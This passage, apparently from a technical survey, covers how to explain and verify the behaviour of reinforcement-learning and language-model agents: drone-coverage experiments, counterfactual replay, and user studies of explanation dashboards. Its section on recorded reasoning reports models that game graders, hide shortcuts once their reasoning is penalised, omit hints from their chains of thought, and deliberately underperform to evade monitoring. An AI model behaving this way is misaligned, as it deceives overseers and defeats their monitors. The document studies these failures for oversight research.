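The counts don't support this. Q-learning had 1,784 reported handovers, about three times SARSA's 590. If fewer handovers led to better results, SARSA should have come first. Only the comparison with DQN fits the claim. The thesis, submitted a year after the paper, repeats both the counts and the claim.

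It is also unclear how a handover could lower the reward, which is the total number of connected users, since a user who passes from one drone to the other stays connected. Perhaps two drones that fly close together cover the same people, which would both cause handovers and waste coverage. A developer could use the same record to check whether the reward fell when the drones were close together, but a correlation in a trace would not prove a cause, a problem discussed in the next section.

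The paper also suggests that the low handover counts for SARSA and Q-learning show drones perceiving each other's intentions. But two drones that settled far apart would have few handovers even if neither was aware of the other. To support the claim, the researchers would need a baseline, such as the counts for two drones that each trained alone and then flew together for the first time.

The stored data were correct, but people made a mistake when they turned the query results into a sentence. A sentence template that software fills in from the counts, like the one about corridor B in the previous section, could not have ranked Q-learning below SARSA.

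### One run of each algorithm

The ranking of the three algorithms is uncertain. Each full history contains 40,000 versions, exactly the number that one training run produces, so each algorithm appears to have been trained only once. The paper mentions no repeated runs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random draws). With different draws, the same algorithm might find a good position early or never.

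Ten episodes of one run can't replace ten separate runs, because the agent keeps what it has learned from one episode to the next. A lucky discovery in episode 1 helps in all the later ones. DQN did best in its ninth episode of ten and Q-learning in its third, so DQN may still have been improving when training stopped.

Repeating the runs would give some idea of how much of the difference between the algorithms is luck. If two equally good algorithms are each trained three times, all three runs of the first will beat all three runs of the second by chance 1 time in 20. With five runs each, this falls to 1 in 252. Detecting smaller differences, where the results overlap, would take more runs. Storage would not have been an obstacle, since the full histories of ten runs per algorithm would take up about 4.2 GB.

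### Feeding the history back into training

In the 2023 follow-up, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues let the monitor change one of the agent's settings during training: the discount factor γ, which determines how much the agent values later rewards. Developers usually fix such a setting before training, and they find a good value by training many agents and comparing them. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues tried to find one within a single training run.

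Four drones, all using DQN, served 1,050 users for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Whenever three successive episodes matched the stability pattern described earlier, a program attached to the temporal graph applied this rule:

1. If the mean reward over the three episodes is the highest so far, keep the current discount factor and remember both numbers.
2. Otherwise, usually go back to the discount factor that produced the highest mean.
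3. With a small probability, try a different value instead, either at random or a fixed amount above or below the current one.

The program applied the epsilon-greedy rule again, this time to choose a setting instead of a move. It sent its choice to the drones through the message broker, and the database recorded the change.

The researchers compared this way of setting the discount factor with four others. One of them, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to predict which value to try next.

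| Method | Starting value | When it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 0.9 | Never | Lower than the history-based rule |
| Grid search | 0.9 | Down by 0.1 every 10 episodes | Reached a similar level, then dipped sharply in episodes 70 to 80 |
| Random search | Random | Every 10 episodes | Fluctuated, close to the fixed value |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.5 | Every 10 episodes | Peaked at episode 42, fell from episode 71 and did not recover |
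| History-based rule | 0.5 | When the reward was stable but no better than before | Best overall, near its maximum from episode 32 |

The history-based rule reached its highest reward in episode 74, with an average of 727 connected users and a discount factor of 0.204. At that value, a reward two steps later counts only 4% as much as an immediate one, so the drones were hardly planning ahead.

The comparison put the other methods at a disadvantage. Developers normally use grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation to choose among complete training runs, then keep the best value. Here, these methods had to change the value every ten episodes, even after finding a good one. Only the history-based rule could return to a good value and keep it. A fairer test would let the other methods do this too.

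### Starting values and the supposed optimum

A second experiment compared the history-based rule with keeping the discount factor fixed, using nine starting values from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule reached a higher maximum from every starting value and a higher median from all but 0.2 and 0.3. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues take this as a sign that the best value lies between those two, where any change is likely to worsen performance.

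The rule's performance depended heavily on its starting value. It connected an average of 636 users over the run when it started from 0.5, but only 310, its worst result, from 0.9. The researchers note that the value was still moving in the right direction when training ended. They also cite 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range for this setting, so a developer who followed convention would start where the rule did worst. In the first experiment, the rule started from its best value, while the fixed value and grid search it was compared with both started at 0.9. Parra Ullauri's thesis is inconsistent on this point, giving a starting value of 0.9 in its table but the centre of the range in its text.

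The grid search also casts some doubt on 0.204 as the best value. If it began at 0.9 and went down by 0.1 every ten episodes, it was using 0.2 in episodes 70 to 80, when its reward dipped. Perhaps the best discount factor depends on what the agent has already learned, or perhaps the dip was bad luck. There were too few runs to tell. The follow-up reports 20 runs in total, and the second experiment alone needs 18 (nine starting values, with and without the rule), so each setting had about one run. The paper says that performance "significantly improved" but gives no significance test.

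The rule also adds settings that someone must choose: how many episodes to compare, how much variation counts as stable, how often to try a new value and how large each change should be. The researchers tested the rule on one discount factor in one simulation, and adjusting several settings at once remains future work.

The follow-up is a rather limited test of history-based explanation. The rule needs only the latest three episodes, the best mean reward and the discount factor that produced it. A few lines of code could store these without a temporal graph. The graph was more useful afterwards, when the researchers queried it for every change the monitor had made and plotted the discount factor against the reward.

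Once a monitor can adjust the agent, developers need a record of those changes, because a new discount factor alters what the Q-values mean. If a drone expects 100 connected users at every future step, the Q-value is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 with a discount factor of 0.9, but 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 125 with a factor of 0.2. A developer who saw only the Q-values would think the drone now expected far fewer users, when only the weight it gave to future steps had changed.

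## Checking that an explanation is true of the agent

An explanation based on correct data can still be wrong, as the drone researchers' mistake about handovers showed, so somebody also has to check the explanation against the agent.

### Faithful, plausible and consistent with the log

A faithful explanation reports what produced the behaviour, and a plausible one convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a program that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Training makes the program's explanations more convincing, regardless of how the model made its decisions. The paper argues that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind.

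An explanation can sound reasonable and fit an accurate log but still be false. The log of the corridor robot's actions shows that its first four trips went A, B, A, B. This fits the explanation "the robot takes turns", but nothing in the robot's rule makes it alternate. It took B at step 2 because it was exploring, and at step 4 because the trip at step 3 was bad.

### Is the record complete enough for this question?

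For a simple learning agent, the supervisor can check the record by recalculating each rating from the previous rating, the action and the reward. If the message for step 3 had gone missing, A's rating would have dropped from 8 to 5 with no recorded trip to explain it, so the supervisor would know that something was missing. The step numbers would show that only one message was lost, so the supervisor could also work out that the missing reward was 2.

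A mismatch can also mean that somebody changed the learning rate and nobody logged it. But recalculation can't reveal a fact that was never part of the calculation, such as the crowd in the corridor, so a record that explains why the agent chose B may still not explain why the trip went badly.

Some software answers "what if" questions entirely from the log. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that follows the links between events to find which ones depend on the event in question. The method assumes that the log is closed, meaning roughly that nothing outside it matters, and few agents that work among people will have such a log.

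### Which version of the policy acted?

As the corridor example showed, an explanation of step 4 has to use the ratings from step 4. With a neural network, it is easier to make the mistake of explaining a past action with a later version of the agent, and harder to notice it. For example, one method from Milani and colleagues' survey blurs part of a game image and measures how much the policy's output changes. If a developer runs it today on an image from last week, it shows which parts of the image affect today's network, which may differ from the one that acted last week.

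The monitor can prevent this by storing a version number with every decision. The developer then loads that version, gives it the recorded observation and compares its Q-values with the logged ones. The robot's present table fails this test because its value for A is 7.625, while the logged value is 5. In large training systems, the copies of the network that choose actions often lag behind the copy that learns, so the time of a decision may not identify the version.

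A language model's name may not settle the version either, since a provider can update the model without renaming it.

### Changing the event and running it again

The strongest test of a cited cause is counterfactual replay, which means changing the cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. To test whether the bad trip caused the choice of B, the supervisor goes back to step 3, replaces the reward of 2 with the usual 8, and repeats the update. A's rating becomes 8 + 0.5 × (8 − 8) = 8.

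| Reward at step 3 | A's rating at step 4 | B's rating at step 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (recorded) | 5 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6 | B |
| 8 (usual) | 8 | 6 | A |

With the usual reward, the robot would have taken A, so the bad trip was a cause of its choice. This result depends on which alternative reward is tried. As the middle row shows, the robot would still have taken B after a reward of 3, so somebody who tried only that value might have concluded that the bad trip was not a cause.

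The choice of alternative can also make an ordinary event count as a cause. If the trip through B at step 2 had earned 2 instead of 6, B's rating would have fallen to 4, and the robot would have taken A at step 4. Yet few people would cite that trip as the reason, because nothing unusual happened on it. An explanation should therefore state the comparison it makes, as in "because the trip earned 2 instead of the usual 8".

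Changing one event at a time can miss causes when either one alone would have been enough. Suppose A had earned −4 on two trips before the decision, which would have lowered its rating from 8 to 2 and then to −1. Replacing only the first reward with 8 gives a final rating of 2, and replacing only the second gives 5. Both are below B's 6, so the robot still takes B. Neither bad trip seems to have made a difference, although the robot would have taken A if both had gone well. Changing both together reveals this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the history.

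The corridor replay also runs out of data after one decision. In the changed history, the robot takes A at step 4, but the log has no reward for A there because the robot actually took B. The supervisor can still work out that A's rating at step 5 would be 8 + 0.5 × (r − 8), where r is the unknown reward, so the robot would take A again if r were above 4. The supervisor needs a simulator to continue the replay further.

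A replay also creates events that never happened in the original run, and these must not get mixed up with the real ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the original event and recording the changed run as a new branch. The replacement event identifies the event it replaces and the replay that created it.

### Randomness in a replay

The robot's choice at step 4 also depended on a random draw. If the monitor logged the draw, the supervisor can reuse it to answer a question about that one decision. Suppose the robot had picked B at random. It would have picked B with either reward, so the bad trip would not have caused the choice.

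Without the original random draw, the supervisor can only repeat step 4 many times and compare frequencies. With ε = 0.1, the robot takes A in 5% of repeats after a reward of 2 and in 95% after a reward of 8. The bad trip therefore greatly changed the odds of the robot taking A, but there is still about a 5% chance that it made no difference to what the robot did that day.

Language models add randomness that developers can't fully control. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects rounding, and that order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. A model that runs locally, handles one request at a time and has a fixed seed replays exactly. For hosted models, the software reports how often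 the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo to separate the effect of changing an action from the effect of giving the agent another try. The software first repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue from there. In the placebo run, it keeps the original action at that point and also lets the agent continue. If the agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs after the replacement and in 5 of 10 after the placebo, most of the apparent repair came from the extra try.

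Averaging over several replays reduces the effect of random variation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) used replays to give coding agents feedback in training, and deliberately corrupted a share of the replayed steps. Performance declined gradually, and averaging two replays instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Averaging does not remove a systematic shift, however. If a shop has raised its prices since the original run, every replay of a shopping agent will use the new prices.

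### Changed surroundings

An agent's mistake can affect later behaviour in two ways, because it changes both the world and the text the agent reads. Suppose a coding agent deletes a settings file at step 10 and makes a bad repair at step 20. A developer could remove the deletion from the agent's context and rerun step 20. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that this measures only the direct effect of what the agent was shown. The file is still gone, so the agent faces a history without the deletion and a folder without the file, a combination that might never occur. To measure the total effect, the developer has to go back to before step 10 and restore the file as well.

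Existing tools replay an agent's run in different ways, and their descriptions don't always make clear what they restored. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes from there. CausalFlow runs the later steps again where it can and predicts their results where it can't. REFLECT adds a repair message to a recorded conversation, but its paper doesn't explain how it restores the state of the world or measure how closely a replay matches the original.

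A narrow change gives a clearer answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies a search agent that receives ten documents at each step. It deletes one document, keeps everything before that step identical, and lets the agent continue. It attributes any change in the agent's behaviour to the missing document. That inference is safe only if the agent would behave exactly as before when rerun with all ten documents, so this test also needs a placebo when the model is random.

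### When nobody can run it again

Researchers can't put a physical robot back in the exact situation they observed. According to *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), field studies normally build a digital version of that situation and run the alternative there. The result then also depends on the quality of the simulation. Even a well-controlled rerun does not prove a cause by itself. Researchers still have to report repeats, controls and other possible causes.

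If no simulator exists, the supervisor can look for comparisons in the history. Perhaps the robot made 40 other trips through A with rewards below 4, and switched to B straight after 36 of them. This supports the explanation, although something else, such as the lunchtime crowd, could have caused both the low rewards and the switches. With a single case and no known update rule, the supervisor can honestly say only that the robot took B just after a bad trip through A, not that it took B because of that trip.

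### Three answers to "why"

People who ask why an agent did something may want to know what it saw, how it ranked its options or where that ranking came from. Each answer can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

| Answer | Corridor robot at step 4 | Language-model agent | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | The entrance, as on every trip | The text in its context | Change the input and rerun the same version |
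| How it ranked the actions | B at 6, A at 5 | The probability of each possible tool call | Recalculate the choice from the logged values |
| What experience produced the ranking | A reward of 2 at step 3 | The training that set its weights | Change the experience and repeat the learning |

The corridor robot's observations don't explain its change from A to B, because the entrance looked the same each time. When a language-model agent with fixed weights behaves differently in two sessions, the explanation is often the text in its context, since the model was the same in both. Agents that keep written lessons from earlier tasks put some of their experience into the context, where a developer can test a lesson's effect in minutes by deleting it and rerunning the task. Testing the effect of something the model learned in training takes much more time and computation.

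### Tracing a decision to training

Milani and colleagues review several ways to find out which training experiences mattered. Dao and colleagues (2018) recorded states during training and weighted them by their importance to different decisions. A developer could then see which experiences most influenced a decision, but not how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour. Gottesman and colleagues (2020) looked for experiences whose removal would greatly change the estimated Q-values, which can show that an estimate rests on very little data.

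Removing an experience from a stored dataset leaves the rest of the data unchanged, but an agent that learns as it acts would have collected different data without that experience. Without the bad trip, for example, the corridor robot would have taken A at steps 4 and 5 if A's rewards stayed normal. Estimating how much an experience mattered by deleting it from the data can therefore give quite a different answer from working out what the agent would have done without it.

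Data Shapley values, which Cheng and colleagues describe, account for experiences that matter only in combination. Each value is the average difference one experience makes when it is added to every possible subset of the others. Twenty experiences have more than a million subsets, so nobody could calculate this exactly for the drones' 40,000 decisions, and researchers use approximations. Cheng and colleagues also describe a check for any method that ranks steps or data by importance. Researchers remove the highest-ranked items and see whether the agent's performance drops sharply, then remove the lowest-ranked items and see whether performance holds up.

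A developer can also compare the agent before and after learning by giving two saved versions the same observations and listing the decisions on which they differ. The robot's version from step 3 chooses A at the entrance and the version from step 4 chooses B, so the cause must lie in the single update between them. Two saved copies of a network, however, might be 1,000 updates apart. If the developer can rebuild the versions in between, and the preference changed only once, testing the middle version and halving the range each time finds the responsible update in about ten tests. That update may only have completed a change that earlier updates had started.

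With large language models, researchers usually compare the effects of whole kinds of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This "Hacker Opus" cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the regular model on ethical tests that had nothing to do with grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, it would do things it otherwise refused to do. The comparison linked the cheating to a kind of training task and to the situation that brings it out, but it can't show which of those tasks led to any particular act.

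*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes a broader set of behaviours to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. The measures include 50,000 anonymised user prompts and a coding task on which the model can cheat. Automated raters label the responses, and many of the responses they flag are probably false positives.

Training can also strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers use a certain shortcut, against 20% of the wrong ones. Overall, 40% of answers use it. If training raises the share of correct answers to 75% and those two rates stay the same, the shortcut appears in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of answers, although the reward depended only on correctness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that such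 changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The paper's estimates closely matched the changes measured in language models during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Both methods explain a trend in behaviour over training, so they belong with global explanations.

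### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the monitor records this reasoning, the trace seems to contain the agent's own explanation of each step, and that is useful evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a test in which a second language model checked a reasoning model for cheating on coding tasks during its training. The second model detected cheating much better when it had access to the reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

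But the reasoning is also output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

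Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that the run was small and not part of any production model. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the run. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall.

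This also affects how far a transcript that mentions no shortcut can be trusted. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs contain a shortcut and it never mentions one that it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, about 1.2% of the transcripts that mention no shortcut come from runs that contain one. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the figure is 3.9%. An admission remains good evidence of a shortcut in both cases. Google's policy, quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A developer who wants to rely on recorded reasoning should know whether the model's training followed a similar rule.

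Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

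*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the kind of training predicted them better than model size did. It also matters which text a monitor reads, because by a keyword count about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. These rates are approximate, since three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

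A hint test covers only one planted influence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether the written steps matter at all, by removing a step and checking whether the answer changes. On film reviews with mixed signals, such as bad acting but a beautiful story, removing a step changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases for three of the models. For a fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66% on every task. A low figure doesn't prove that the written steps have no effect on the answer, because two steps may contain the same information, like the two bad trips above.

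In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Their reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as their reasoning for matching answers, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o, an older model, was an exception because its reasoning changed with its answer.

Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the written reasoning and judged the model better behaved overall than its predecessor. It still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning.

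Asking the agent afterwards does not solve the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has private access to its own reasons.

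### Does a history ever reach the mechanism?

An explanation based on a behavioural history can pass every check so far without showing what happens inside a neural network. This hardly matters for the corridor robot, because its table and selection rule are the whole mechanism. In a deep Q-network, however, the logged value of 5 is itself an output, and the log doesn't show how millions of weights produced it. Liu and colleagues express the same reservation about their method for tracing actions to sources.

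The objection matters most when different mechanisms produce the same record. Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, raises the worry that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that is only gaming a test. Schoen doubts that today's incidents come from models with such goals. But if the two models behaved identically in every recorded run, no query of the record could tell them apart, and they might behave very differently once the stakes changed.

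The usual reply is that many oversight questions are about the agent's behaviour, and experiments on behaviour can answer them. A manager may want to know whether the agent had approval to delete a file, which instruction led it to do so, and what change would prevent it next time. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short function that returns random numbers, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30. They could conclude that the names had misled the model without knowing which parts of the network were involved. A programmer could act on that conclusion without knowing this either.

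They also tested whether tools that read a network's internal activity help to predict the results of such experiments. A strong language model read a transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Its estimates were no better with any of three tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually identified both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

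This result only partly supports the reply. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only behaviours whose causes a clean edit to the prompt could reveal, and they did not let the tools alter the network's activity. They note that such tools are most valuable where no experiment of this kind is possible, such as when asking whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. A behavioural record can show that the model behaved well in the test, but whether it would do the same when it believes nobody is watching depends on the mechanism.

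## Checking that an explanation helps the person who asked

A true explanation can still be useless. The supervisor could ask about corridor B, get an accurate printout of every rating, reward and setting up to step 4, and still not know why the robot chose as it did.

### What a useful answer contains

Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, take four requirements for explanations from Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things. An explanation should show why one thing happened instead of another, because that is usually what people want to know. It should select a few causes, and these should be real causes, not statistical associations. It should also be part of a conversation, so that the person asking can follow up and the explainer can find out what that person already knows. Anyone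 who supervises a running agent also needs the answer in time and needs to know how certain it is.

Suppose the supervisor asks why the robot took corridor B at step 4. A good answer might appear a few seconds later: "The robot took B rather than A because its previous trip, through A, earned 2 instead of the usual 8. The log doesn't show what went wrong in the corridor, and there is about a 5% chance that the robot picked B at random." A bad answer, also true, might appear in the next morning's report: "At step 4 the agent selected action 1 (Q = 6.00) under an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5."

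| Requirement | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the comparison the supervisor has in mind | Yes, B instead of A | No, A is missing |
| Selects a few causes | Yes, one bad trip | No, the settings were the same on every trip |
| Fits what the supervisor knows | Yes, it uses the corridors' names | No, it uses terms from the code |
| Comes in time | Yes, somebody can still go and look at corridor A | No, whatever was in the corridor has probably gone |
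| Includes the uncertainty | Yes, about the random draw and about the corridor | No |

The bad answer might suit an engineer who suspects that someone has changed the exploration rate, so filling in this checklist requires knowing who is asking.

Selecting causes to show a reader differs from selecting events to store. Metzger and colleagues point out that ETeMoX filters events to keep its stored model to a manageable size, whereas their own system filters them to save developers mental effort. In one of the drone runs, the exploration pattern still kept 562 decisions, far more than most people would read to answer one question.

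Faster explanations can also be less reliable. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that explains an action by finding a similar situation where the agent would have acted differently. The paper tests four methods on an agent that moves hire bikes between five simulated stations. The fastest uses a neural network to generate the alternative situation. After more than half a day of training, it took less than a millisecond per answer, but 18% of the situations it generated were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. The other three methods use a simulator to search for situations the agent could have reached. All the situations they found were possible, but each answer took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes. That is fast enough for a developer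 but probably too slow for someone deciding whether to stop a robot.

### Four ways to test usefulness

The checklist can catch a poor answer before anyone receives it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give people a task with a known solution and see how well they do.

| Test | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do next | People can do well just by knowing what it usually does |
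| Planted fault | Find a fault that the researchers built in | Real faults may be harder to find or to describe |
| Goal identification | Say which goal the agent learned to pursue | Different goals can lead to similar behaviour |
| Choosing between agents | Pick the better of two agents, or of two versions of one agent | Guessing is right half the time |

Most earlier studies of explanations for reinforcement learning tested them by asking people to predict the agent's actions. This can be a weak test. In the corridor robot example, someone who always guesses A is right on five of the eight trips, while someone who knows both ratings before every trip is right on six, missing only the two exploration steps. Even a perfect explanation of the ratings would therefore add only one correct answer.

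It is better to ask about something the person hasn't seen, such as whether the robot will prefer A or B after its next trip through A. After step 8, the robot rates A at 7.625 and B at 6. If the next trip through A earns 3, A's rating will fall to 5.3125 and the robot will prefer B. If it earns 5, A's rating will fall only to 6.3125 and the robot will still prefer A. A supervisor who understands how one bad trip can change the ranking has a chance of predicting both outcomes, while one who thinks the robot takes turns has no reason to answer differently in the two cases.

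Hamid, Dodge and colleagues point out that just counting right and wrong predictions can also mislead. A person who wrongly predicts B at step 7, where the robot rates A at 6.5 and B at 6, has missed a small difference. The same mistake at step 1, where the ratings are 8 and 6, is more serious. One remedy is to score each wrong prediction by the difference in ratings, which is 0.5 at step 7 and 2 at step 1. In a study with 69 participants, Hamid and colleagues used a measure called Loss in Value to find out which people their explanations served well and when.

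The supervisor of a learning agent may need to know whether its latest update helped, so a natural test of an explanation is whether it helps people choose between two versions of the agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then compared its policies before and after the update. Some saw no demonstration, while others saw the policies in the same situation, in random situations, or in situations selected to show the difference. People who saw the selected situations were significantly better at detecting whether the update had helped or harmed the agent. The comparison of saved versions described in the previous section could supply such situations.

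This kind of test needs more questions than the others because guesses are so often right. A person who guesses has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten questions right when each has two options, compared with about 0.4% when each has four.

### XRL-DINE and its software engineers

The system that Metzger and colleagues tested, XRL-DINE, records the agent's Q-values at each step and shows them on a dashboard, where a developer can also go back to past decisions. It works only with agents whose reward is divided into parts. In their example, an agent manages a simulated web application by adding or removing servers and changing how many pages include optional content, such as recommendations. Its reward combines user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. Each part has a sub-agent with its own Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest total across the sub-agents.

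Suppose the Q-values at one step are as follows:

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Add a server | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

The agent changes nothing, although adding a server would have been better for revenue. If the difference is large enough, the dashboard marks the decision and fills in a prepared sentence to explain that a server would have helped revenue but satisfaction was more important at that moment. A developer who disagrees can change the reward weights. The thresholds control how many decisions the dashboard marks, from almost none to all.

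XRL-DINE meets Miller's requirements for comparison and selection, but Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet causal or conversational. It also shows only how the agent ranked its actions, so a developer who wants to know which experience led to a Q-value would still have to trace that value's history.

The first evaluation of XRL-DINE, in 2022, involved no developers. In the 2023 study, 54 people completed an online questionnaire about 21 time steps of the web application. About 82% were students or researchers and 11% worked in industry. The participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about why the system was in a certain state, what else the agent might have done, and which goal it was pursuing.

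On average they got 76% right, whereas guessing would give 21%. A third of them answered everything correctly. Scores on individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%, and the two lowest were on questions about why the agent had made one decision instead of another. If Miller is right, these are the questions people most want to ask.

The figure of 0.67 is the number of correct answers per minute, so each correct answer took about a minute and a half, not about two-thirds of a minute as reported in the paper.

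The study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argued that people without XRL-DINE could only have guessed, making the comparison unfair. But the dashboard also contains ordinary graphs of the system's state, its rewards and the agent's actions. A software engineer could probably work out some answers from these alone, especially about why the system was in a certain state. The most informative control group would see these graphs but none of the extra analysis.

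Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) later published a longer journal version under the same title, which reports a study with 73 software engineers. This time they gave only one of two groups access to XRL-DINE, and they also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. This design can test whether the dashboard as a whole helps, but not which parts of it do.

In the 2023 study, participants also rated the dashboard after using it. For usefulness, 64% of the ratings were positive and 15% negative, and for ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative. The statement that XRL-DINE would make their job easier got the most positive ratings, at 72%, although most of the participants were in universities and the tasks were simplified. Only 22 of the 54 participants had correctly answered all the control questions, so most of the people who rated the dashboard had misunderstood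 something about it or about the agent. The questions covered basics such as the agent's goals and what each part of the dashboard displays. The 22 who answered them all correctly got 82% of the tasks right.

### Finding a planted fault with ASQ-IT

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies of ASQ-IT, the system that searches for video clips of a driving agent. The first tested whether people with no training in logic can use the menus. They recruited 40 people online, gave them about ten minutes of training, and excluded two who had finished suspiciously fast. The participants matched queries to clips or to written descriptions, with four options each time. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and participants did better than chance on all six. About 90% of the wrong answers came from the misunderstandings described earlier, about car positions and the middle of the clip.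 Participants rated the system's effectiveness positively and its efficiency neutrally.

These results concern the queries, and a person can understand a query without learning anything about the agent. The second study therefore used a planted fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy of trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this, suggested what might trigger the change, and then tested their ideas with an explanation system. Amitai and colleagues gave eight of them ASQ-IT and five HIGHLIGHTS, which shows clips that an algorithm has selected as important.

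| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing their ideas (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

This favours ASQ-IT, but with only 13 people it could easily be chance. Five of them found the trigger, and if the choice of system had made no difference, at least four of those five would still have been in the ASQ-IT group nearly a third of the time.

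The change in scores is also hard to interpret. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better ideas, so its scores had more room to fall. At first, people could score 2 by listing the right trigger among several. The final answer had to be a single trigger, so a score of 2 was no longer possible, and anyone who started with a 2 had to move up or down.

The reason for the difference is clearer from the interviews than from the scores. One ASQ-IT user tested the idea that lane 2 mattered by searching, without specifying a lane, for clips where the car was above another car. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't request the cases that might prove them wrong. Three of the five had the right trigger but abandoned it for a vaguer one. One of them complained that seeing the same behaviour again wouldn't help, because the task was to refute an idea.

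The same should apply to a stored history, where a supervisor also needs to see the bad trips after which the robot didn't switch corridors. Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could start with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then use ASQ-IT to explore particular behaviour.

### Identifying the agent's goal

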